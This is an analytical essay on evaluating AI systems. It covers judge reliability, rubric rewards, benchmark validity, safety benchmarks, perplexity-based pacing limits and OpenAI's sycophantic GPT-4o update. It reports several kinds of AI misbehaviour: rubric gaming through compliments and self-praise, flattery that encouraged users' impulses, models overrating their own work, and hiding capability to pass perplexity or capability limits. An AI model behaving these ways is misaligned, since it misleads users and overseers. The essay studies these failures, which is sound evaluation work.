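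Someone then has to combine the parts, which requires giving each a weight. Shi and Knox find the weights by asking people to choose between imaginary outcomes. Suppose the company's managers are sure only that honesty has between zero and eight times the weight of programming skill. They could ask themselves whether they would prefer a model that is one standard deviation more honest or a model that is four standard deviations better at programming. If they choose the more honest model, honesty has more than four times the weight of programming skill, and two more questions like this narrow the range to a width of one. However, the method treats every answer as correct, so a single careless answer can permanently rule out the true weights.

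Asking testers to choose between two options also avoids the problem that one tester's mark of 7 may be another's 5. If a tester is generally lenient, the leniency applies to both models and cancels out. But a comparison doesn't record how much better the chosen model is, which can be useful to know.

In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers judged 135 research proposals that an AI system had written. Four researchers read each group of three proposals, scored them from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher was strongly confident after discussion that one proposal was better than another, two researchers from outside that discussion agreed 68% of the time. Agreement rose to 83% among pairs of proposals that the first researcher had scored at least two points apart, though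 only 18 pairs remained. Filtering judgments this way picks out the clear cases but doesn't make anyone better at judging the close ones.

People who compare options also need to know which quality they are judging. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) concludes that overall preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety, drawing on 26,804 choices that clinicians made between pairs of AI-written medical answers and more than 376,000 ratings of single criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. A company that wants to know about honesty should therefore ask testers which model was more honest, not which one they preferred.

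The clinicians didn't know which model had written which answer. Blinding stops judges from marking an answer by its model's reputation, although it can't hide a confident style. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues ran a small blind test by entering two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for a research fellowship. Nobody noticed that the proposals were AI-written, and one came last while the other came 37th out of 74.

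AI judges need blinding too, and many also change their answer when the order of the options is switched. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares models' research proposals using an AI judge with no proposal of its own in the contest. The judge saw each of 1,200 anonymous pairs in both orders. When its two verdicts conflicted, the researchers reported the conflict and left that pair out of the ranking.

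### Averaging several judges

If judges' errors are independent, averaging n judges divides the variance of the error by n. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the resulting formula in 1910:

reliability of the average = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

Here r is the reliability of one judge. With r at 0.3, five judges together have a reliability of 1.5/2.2, or about 0.68. The table also shows the expected gain for the company choosing among ten models.

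| Testers | Reliability of their average mark | Expected gain, using the benchmark as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 3.49 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 4.11 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 4.43 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 4.63 |

Researchers can't observe r directly, so they usually estimate it from how well judges agree. The formula can then mislead, because judges who share a bias also agree with one another. Suppose honesty has a variance of 1 among the models, and each tester's marks contain an error with a variance of 2.33. If all of that error is independent, r is 0.3. Now suppose 0.5 of the error variance comes from a liking for warm manners that every tester shares. Any two testers' marks will then have a correlation of 0.45, and the formula will give five testers a reliability of 0.80. But only 54% of the variance in their average comes from honesty, because averaging does not remove the shared bias.

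The same weakness affects automatic measures. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) had AI systems search for better algorithms for a class of logic puzzles. Other AI systems wrote 42 different measures of a good algorithm, and the researchers gave more weight to measures whose rankings agreed more with the rest. They acknowledge that this can't distinguish a well-informed majority from "an echo chamber of redundant proxies". In a later comparison, a search guided by the combined measure reached puzzles with 1,280 variables. A search guided by a single expert-chosen measure reached 2,560 on one attempt and 640 on another. The comparison is weak because there were so few runs, but it fits the expectation that averaging protects against a bad measure and also dilutes a very good one.

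Averaging also does little when judges are close to guessing. Before discussion, the researchers in the TASTE study agreed only 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. If scores and errors follow normal distributions, the reliability of a single judge was roughly 0.09. Averaging two such judges raises it to 0.17, and reaching 0.68 would take about twenty. In an early trial, Baig and colleagues found that AI-written and human-written proposals each won about half the time. But the judges also agreed only about half the time, so the tie was almost no evidence of whether the proposals were equally good.

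Discussion can fix errors that averaging only dilutes. In 17% of the disagreements in the TASTE study, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Two people who have just talked will agree more whether or not they are right, so it was important to compare their judgements with those of researchers who had taken no part in the discussion. Among strongly confident judgements, agreement with these outside researchers rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after it, while averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%. Across all levels of confidence, however, agreement fell from 53% to 49%. The groups are small enough for chance to explain much of this.

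Each researcher had about six minutes to judge each proposal before discussion. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Giving each judge more time may well help more than adding judges, and a company can check this by letting a few testers take a week and seeing whether their marks change.

### Checking ratings against later outcomes

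Agreement among judges can't reveal a bias they all share, but later events sometimes can. A company could record its testers' marks before release and compare them with the false statements users report over the following year. If models with high marks turn out no more truthful than the others, the marks didn't measure truthfulness.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) carried out a time-consuming check of this kind in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. In earlier work, experts had rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. The new study recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea, which they each spent more than 100 hours carrying out. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the language model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones, which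 closed the gap. Random assignment kept the study from testing only ideas that the researchers already liked.

Such checks are slow, and an outcome that is easy to record may also be a proxy. User reports of false statements, for example, leave out the ones that users believed.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a list of written criteria that a judge scores one by one. For a question about chest pain, the list might include telling the user to call an ambulance and not recommending a drug without asking about allergies. If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, then

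score = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Developers can train a language model on mathematics by checking its final answers, but they can't check advice about chest pain that way. Instead, they can have another model score the advice against a rubric, then train the first model to score higher.

Gunjal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Language models wrote a separate list of criteria for each training question, guided by a reference answer, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting scores. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, this model scored up to about 30% higher in relative terms than one trained on an AI judge's single overall mark. The best version showed the judge the whole list and asked for one mark, instead of adding up scores for each criterion. But HealthBench also grades answers by rubric, so some of the gain may come from learning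 what graders with lists look for.

A second study, *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang and colleagues, 2025), used more than 10,000 rubrics to train a 30-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 examples. The model's average score on open-ended benchmarks rose by 5.2 percentage points. In early runs it also learned to game the rubrics by opening with compliments on the user's question and praising the quality of its own answer. The researchers looked through answers with suspiciously high rewards, described the tricks they found and added a rubric that penalised them. This works only for tricks that somebody notices, so it can't penalise flattery subtle enough to pass for courtesy.

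### Whether AI judges can replace experts

Experts are the most expensive part of all these methods, so an AI judge that could stand in for them would make good readings cheap. Baig and colleagues built their benchmark to test whether AI models can do this. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher had a clear preference and was highly confident in it. They estimate that other experienced researchers match those preferences 77% of the time. The best of the 19 AI models they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60%. None of the other 18 did reliably better than guessing, and the lowest score was 41%.

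With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a sampling error of about 10 percentage points either way, so even the best result is only narrowly above chance. Kimi K3 and Opus 5 came out after Fable 5 but scored lower.

Some of the errors arose because the models gave too much credit to proposals that neatly answered the question they had been set, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. Baig and colleagues also asked five leading models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their judgments of importance, which for most of the models had almost no correlation with the researchers' preferences. Their judgments of novelty had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but played almost no part in the models' overall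 preferences. An AI judge might therefore do better if people asked it only about novelty and judged the rest themselves. That would need testing on new pairs, since the pattern was found after the fact.

AI judges do better when a proposal has a definite flaw to find. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment plans from published papers, planted a methodological flaw in a copy of each and asked models which version was sounder. Claude Opus 5 was right on 77.9% of 1,858 pairs, though the models still tended to favour flawed plans that looked more specific or conventional. *LigBench* (2026) is more encouraging still. It found strong agreement between AI judges and PhD-level researchers on 100 pairs of research ideas, especially about how much each idea would contribute. The TASTE pairs would presumably be easier to judge, because a confident expert saw a large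 difference in each, while the LigBench pairs were a random sample. The difference in results therefore probably has more to do with the subject and with what the experts were asked to value than with how the pairs were chosen.

An AI judge can also learn from a particular expert. *TIGER* (2026) trained judges on the choices of two PhD researchers and three AI models. The table shows how often some of these judges matched the choices of each researcher and model.

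| Whose choices the judge should match | Trained on the same person or model | Trained on the other PhD researcher | Trained on Gemini 3.7 | Trained on Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 77% | 75% | 60% | 54% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 80% | 75% | 53% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.7 | 92% | n/a | 92% | 91% |

A judge trained on one researcher's labels was nearly as good at predicting the other's, so the two researchers' tastes overlapped a lot. The judges trained on Haiku's and Gemini's labels were almost interchangeable, but both were poor at predicting the researchers' labels. A panel of such AI judges would agree strongly, and its reliability as estimated by the Spearman–Brown formula would be excellent, but the panel would mostly be repeating one opinion. For questions of taste, AI judges can extend experts' labels to more cases, but they can't yet replace the experts as the source of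 those labels.

### Keeping part of the measure out of training

Once a company has a good measure of honesty, its engineers will want to train on it. If they train on all of it, they can no longer tell whether a higher score means the model is more honest or has learned what testers like, so they need a measure they haven't used in training.

The simplest way to get a better reading is to keep some of the test questions out of training. This catches a model that has memorised answers, but not one that has learned to exploit the judges, because judges who favour a warm manner will also reward it on new questions. The held-out measure should therefore be a different kind of test from the one used in training. A company that trains on rubrics could have a few skilled investigators spend a week trying to catch the model lying, and keep their findings out of training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026)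 followed this principle in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. AI systems developed training methods to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once, and the researchers then checked the methods on a held-out benchmark, in separate audits and on larger models.

A held-out measure also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If engineers consult it after each of thirty training runs and release the model that scores best, they have selected on it, so that model's score will be too high. They can reduce this problem by consulting the measure rarely and keeping fresh questions in reserve. Restricting access to the questions also helps. Baig and colleagues, who suggest using their benchmark to evaluate methods for training research judgement, give it only to AI safety researchers who ask.

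### When the measure replaces the good

A measure can go wrong even if nobody games it, because people may forget that they wanted anything else. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) calls this value capture, in a paper of the same name. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and comes to pursue that version instead. A person might buy a step counter to become healthier and end up caring about steps. Besides the number's inaccuracy, Nguyen objects that people who adopt it stop fitting their values to their own circumstances. Institutions design metrics to mean the same thing everywhere, so the metrics leave out whatever is particular to one person's life or one school's pupils.

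The same could easily happen to research taste, whose measures already differ widely. *TastyBench* defined it as the ability to predict how quickly a paper gathers citations, and leading models did badly, although the paper suggests that citations are a flawed proxy. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI proposals based on the literature up to 2025 fell well short of what researchers published in 2026. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured only skill in designing and interpreting experiments, by how little computation a researcher needs to match an expert's score. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts. These results don't conflict, because they concern different abilities. But a laboratory that trained its models on *TasteVal*'s measure and called the result taste could stop asking whether the models choose problems worth solving.

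A good reply to Nguyen is that values nobody measures are often neglected. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues for more benchmarks in AI safety research and quotes the saying "If you can't measure it, you can't improve it." Laboratories already use benchmarks to speed up work on AI capabilities, and safety research may fall behind without its own. frmsaul accepts that people must still decide which metrics are worth raising, and expects automation to give them more time to do so. This doesn't fully answer Nguyen, because people whose values have been captured by a number stop making that decision.

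The TASTE study suggests that trying to measure a good can reveal its separate parts. Its researchers could reasonably have believed that they shared a sense of good research until they wrote down scores and found that they agreed about as often as chance would predict. In 21% of their disagreements, they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, or combined them differently. Without the scores, they might never have noticed. The measurement became narrow only when someone reduced the answers to one preferred proposal per pair. A company can keep the benefit of measuring by storing testers' separate marks and comments alongside the average, and by occasionally asking testers what the marks have missed.

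## What benchmark scores do and do not show about an AI system

The company used a benchmark to get its exact count, in which Model A solved 814 tasks and Model B solved 791. To get such a count, someone has to choose the tasks, run the models, apply a scoring rule and decide which run to report. Each step can add an error that is not visible in the count.

### How an ability becomes a number

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI developers did, because they wanted to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and anxiety. They call such a quantity a construct, and a test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the construct it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review by Bean and colleagues, lists several checks for construct validity. The tasks should cover every important part of the ability. Scores should correlate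 with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and much less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity).

In one review, 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 27% relied on tasks that were convenient to collect, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

A benchmark made of convenient tasks may leave out most of the ability it is meant to measure. SWE-bench Verified, long a leading test of programming, consists of 500 bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. The research group Epoch AI points out that it mainly tests whether a model can fix simple bugs. A high score is better evidence that a model can fix such bugs than that it can design a new program in another language.

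The lack of statistical tests matters too. Suppose the company's 1,000 tasks are a random sample of the programming work it cares about. Model A's score of 814 then has a standard error of about 12 tasks as an estimate of its performance on all such work. Because both models attempted the same tasks, the standard error of A's 23-task lead depends on how many tasks only one of them solved. If A alone solved 80 tasks and B alone solved 57, the standard error is about 12, so the lead is probably real. If A alone solved 180 and B alone solved 157, the standard error is about 18, and chance could easily explain the lead. The totals are the same in both cases, so the company has to compare the results task by task.

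Scoring rules make mistakes in both directions. Suppose a share p of a model's solutions are correct, and the automatic tests pass 90% of correct solutions and 30% of incorrect ones. Then

measured score = 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p)

When a benchmark grades some solutions wrongly, a model with 50% of its solutions correct can score 60% and one with 60% correct can score 66%, so a real gap of ten points looks like six. OpenAI explains that tests taken from real software projects may reject good solutions because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. Answer keys also contain errors. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, are faulty, so no model can score much above 93% by answering correctly.

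A scoring rule can also reward behaviour that nobody wants. A model that knows 60% of the answers to a four-option exam will score 60% if it admits ignorance on the rest, and about 70% if it guesses. A company that trained its models on that score would be teaching them to guess when they don't know the answer.

Benchmarks lose validity when their tasks leak into training data, which is a particular risk for SWE-bench Verified because its bug fixes are public. If a tenth of the company's tasks had been in Model B's training data and it had memorized every answer, its score would rise from 791 to about 812, almost equal to Model A's.

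A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by choosing which run to report. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the number of tasks a model solves varies slightly from run to run. If that number has a standard deviation of 8 tasks, the best of ten runs will typically be about 12 tasks above the model's true average. Reporting the average of all ten runs would remove this bias.

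### Closer judgements of the same work

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compared SWE-bench's automatic tests with the judgement of maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR reported every approval rate as a share of that 68%. A model with 34% of its changes approved would therefore score 50%.

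The maintainers' approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. Human contributors can usually revise their work after a review, but the models could not, so some of the rejected changes might have been accepted after revision. The human baseline of 68% is also imprecise. It comes from only 47 changes, which gives it a sampling error of about 13 points either way, so the true score of the model rated 50% could be anywhere from about 42% to 62%.

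Cognition, which sells AI coding agents, has tried to build maintainers' judgement into an automatic score. For the first version of its benchmark, according to *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain and defined what would make a solution acceptable, spending over 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's rubric, which covers whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else and whether it follows the project's conventions.

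Cognition reports that FrontierCode has 81% fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro, another programming benchmark. If SWE-Bench Pro wrongly passed 20 out of every 100 bad solutions, FrontierCode would pass about four. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, and the best model in Anthropic's comparison the following month, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 49.1%. FrontierCode's rubric still covers only what maintainers thought of when they wrote it, so a maintainer who reads a new solution can object to something that isn't in the rubric.

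In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempts and miss the most important findings.

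Those grades reflect one organisation's work and standards, so a software company might find a smaller gap or one in the opposite direction. But unlike the index, they are direct evidence about the work Epoch wanted done. Epoch also found that the models rated their own output above better human work, so a cheaper version of the study with AI graders could easily have missed the shortcomings.

### What benchmarks do well

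Human judgement isn't necessarily a better guide. METR's maintainers turned down almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted, and the researchers in the TASTE study agreed about as often as chance would predict. An automatic test returns the same result on the same code every time. Developers can run it on each new version of a model, outsiders can repeat it, and a manager who would rather release Model B can't lower the count by arguing.

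Mistakes in a benchmark can also be found later. Anyone who has the questions can look for wrong answers and overly strict tests, and OpenAI says such flaws are becoming easier to detect. It is much harder to tell afterwards that a tester gave a model an extra point for its pleasant manner.

Different benchmarks also tend to agree. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that a single factor accounted for roughly three-quarters of the variation in language models' scores on a set of capability benchmarks. This supports the benchmarks' convergent validity (whether tests of the same ability agree) but casts doubt on their discriminant validity (whether tests of different abilities can be told apart). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that researchers need both. If a mathematics benchmark correlates as strongly with a law exam as with other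 mathematics benchmarks, its scores may measure general ability much more than mathematical ability in particular.

The Epoch Capabilities Index makes use of this agreement. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, and finds the values that best fit

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

With a slope of 1, a model whose capability matches the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit more capable scores 73%, and one three units more capable scores 95%. A fourth unit would add only about three points, so an old benchmark can't distinguish between today's best models. The index can still compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from enough other models link those benchmarks.

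A general measure of this kind can predict performance on new tasks. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied about 100 public models and found that scores on simple benchmarks predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents carrying out multi-step tasks.

Performance on new tasks is much harder to predict from benchmark scores when models have similar ability. Suppose an index has a correlation of 0.8 with performance on a new kind of task across all models. Among the leading models, index scores might vary only a fifth as much, while models' particular strengths and weaknesses vary as much as before. The correlation among those leaders would then be about 0.26. An index can therefore be an excellent guide to whether this year's models are better than those of three years ago, but little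 help in choosing between the top two. Differences like Epoch's 17-point gap between two tied models are to be expected.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Ren and colleagues asked whether higher scores on safety benchmarks meant that safety research was making progress. They used the common factor in capability benchmarks to give each model a general capability score, then calculated how strongly that score correlated with scores on each safety benchmark.

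Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgements, each had a correlation of about 0.8 with models' general capability. Developers could therefore raise both scores simply by making models more capable. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress in safety. The correlation was even stronger for WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for making weapons, but there more capable models did worse on safety because they knew more of the dangerous material.

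A developer can account for the correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability when it reports a result. Suppose a new model is 1.2 standard deviations more capable than the last one and scores 1 standard deviation higher on a safety benchmark whose correlation with capability is 0.8. The capability gain alone predicts a rise of 0.96, which leaves only 0.04 that the developer could credit to its safety work. Even a rise of 1.5 would be only 0.54 above the prediction, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.6 among equally capable models.

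A benchmark that correlates with capability may still measure something that matters for safety. If a model gives less false medical advice because it knows more medicine, patients benefit whatever the cause. But the improvement doesn't show that a safety technique worked, or that other dangers have fallen too. Ren and colleagues measured how capability and safety scores correlate across existing models, which doesn't show whether a particular technique makes models safer. To find that out, a developer has to train otherwise similar models with and without the technique.

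Later work suggests that "safety" covers several abilities and habits that can change independently. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for example, found three factors in safety scores. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a benchmark made up only of harmful requests, but would be useless to a nurse asking about safe doses. If a model refused more requests, its average across several safety benchmarks could rise even as its truthfulness fell. Benchmarks also can't reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for, such as the flattery in OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o.

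### Perplexity as a limit on AI capability

In late 2026, leading AI companies began to argue in public about using one very precise measure to decide when development should pause. The measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

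loss = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers measure perplexity after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text, and before reinforcement learning, which trains it to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

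*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a shared measure and gives OpenAI's own figures. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these figures fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. They must be losses rather than perplexities, since perplexity can't be below 1. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

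On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each further step. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, dismissed this as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This criticism is too harsh, because a limit that moves can still cause a long delay if the conditions for moving it are strict. But Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or who would decide whether a company had met the conditions.

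Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. Nobody has to choose a list of tasks, and perplexity has kept improving while many benchmarks have become too easy. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the reply from Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan also published Anthropic's figures, but he objects to relying on loss as a limit, mainly because it ignores everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

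The table gives the examples from Kaplan's reply. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which includes many internal benchmarks, so they aren't directly comparable with Epoch's scores, as the reference page *Epoch AI* explains.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
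| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

Capability rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, while loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss of OpenAI's models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If companies had agreed in 2023 to go no further than GPT-4's loss, most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 could still have happened.

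Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a limit on perplexity would slow development. It uses perplexity and release date to predict the Epoch index scores of 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. A limit on perplexity would therefore slow progress to about 52% of its usual pace (uncertainty range 35% to 75%).

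That estimate comes from a period with no limit. Under a limit, companies would have good reason to move researchers and computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and capability at a fixed perplexity might then rise faster than 6.9 points a year. It might also rise more slowly, if reinforcement learning eventually needs better pretrained models. As with the heart drugs, we can't tell from past correlations what an intervention will do. Kaplan also worries that relying more on reinforcement learning could make development more dangerous.

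Companies could also worsen their models' perplexity to make them look less capable than they are. Developers usually want a good score, which is hard to fake without leaked answers, but a developer facing a limit on capability wants a bad one, which is easy to produce. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to some tokens that do occur.

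An auditor would notice that, but a much smaller change would be enough. Suppose one common token makes up 1% of the test text, and a developer changes the model to lower this token's probability from one in ten to one in a million. The loss rises by 0.01 × log(100,000), or about 0.12. OpenAI's total improvement since GPT-3.5 is about 0.2. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors inspect the training methods and data, and briefly retrain models to bring out abilities that a company has hidden. They admit it may be unclear what counts as gaming, for example when a company adopts a new way of dividing text into tokens for other reasons.

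Companies are also hard to compare because they use different tokens, test texts and software. Kaplan compares only the trends in Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses. This problem looks easier to solve, since an independent body could run every model on the same new text and adjust for the differences in tokens. Ivanov did something similar with the open models and found that using code, web pages or a mixture made little difference.

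Larsen and colleagues worry more about what companies would do while they waited. Companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them in a large model, and capability could then jump when the limit rose or when one company broke it. Larsen and colleagues still judge the proposal "good, but less good than other pacing proposals". They point out that the benefit of the extra time may outweigh the harm from the later jump, and they would like the agreement to restrict research on better pretraining methods as well.

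OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than this might suggest. Pachocki said that one weakness of his proposal was that it neglected later training, and he wanted other measurements alongside perplexity. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how much of its research AI carries out, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

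These other measures have problems too. A company could deliberately make a model do badly on capability tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Perplexity is therefore worth including, provided companies use it only as a reason to delay a model. A model whose loss is below the agreed limit should have to wait for better safeguards, but a loss above the limit shouldn't count as evidence that a model is safe to build or release. To judge safety, companies need to know whether people can still detect and stop what the model does, and a rough answer from skilled investigators would be more useful than a more precise measurement of loss.

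## Weighing hard-to-measure properties when training and releasing AI systems

In April 2025 OpenAI faced nearly the same choice as the company with Models A and B. A new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's flagship model, had good figures, but a few expert testers thought it was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the figures and released the model, then withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

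OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weights on these signals shape how the finished model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

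Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially judged that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Tests of each change alone can easily miss this kind of combined effect. Suppose the old rewards favoured a candid answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and each of three changes moved the balance 0.4 points towards flattery. The candid answer would still win with any one or two of the changes, but with all three the flattering answer would win by 0.2.

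In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) argues that reinforcement learning with several rewards always optimizes the simplest one. This claim is too strong, since in the example the new rewards change the outcome only once their combined weight is large enough. Lambert also quotes the researcher John Schulman's more useful suggestion that flattery probably results when the same person asks the question and judges the answer. ChatGPT users who press the thumbs-up button are judging answers to their own questions.

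Before the launch, OpenAI put the model through several kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers disliked its tone and style, and some felt it was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
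| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's release process included no test for flattery, and no tester had specifically mentioned it. But OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, discourages flattery. OpenAI considered holding the update back on the testers' impressions alone, but released it because users in the A/B test had responded well.

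The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

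OpenAI concluded that launching had been "the wrong call" and that the testers had noticed something its other checks couldn't detect. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only rough measurements or qualitative signals and A/B tests looked good.

### What the testers' warning was worth

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's account, called it the biggest miss that OpenAI had let automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. But Willison and OpenAI both knew by then that the testers had been right. Before the launch, the value of their warning depended on how often such warnings are right:

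chance of a serious fault, given a warning = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

- p is the share of updates with a serious fault that the other checks miss.
- h is the share of those faulty updates that testers warn about.
- f is the share of sound updates that testers warn about, which is their false-alarm rate.

Suppose one update in twenty has such a fault and testers warn about 60% of them.

| False-alarm rate | Chance of a serious fault, given a warning |
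|---|---|
| 5% | 39% |
| 20% | 14% |
| 50% | 6% |

If testers find something odd in half of all sound updates, their warning hardly changes the 5% chance the company started with. Lambert thinks slightly weird models are common and that it is very hard to say what is off about them, which suggests that false alarms could be frequent. OpenAI's account gives no false-alarm rate, and the company would have had little data to estimate one, because it had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Even testers who flag half of all sound updates would raise no alarm about four in a row about 6% of the time.

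If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model is at least as likely as a candid one to do well in an A/B test that counts approval. The good A/B result was therefore no evidence against flattery, and may have been slight evidence for it. High scores in mathematics and coding had no bearing on whether the model flattered users. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, but checking more signals gives no more reassurance about a fault if none of them responds to it.

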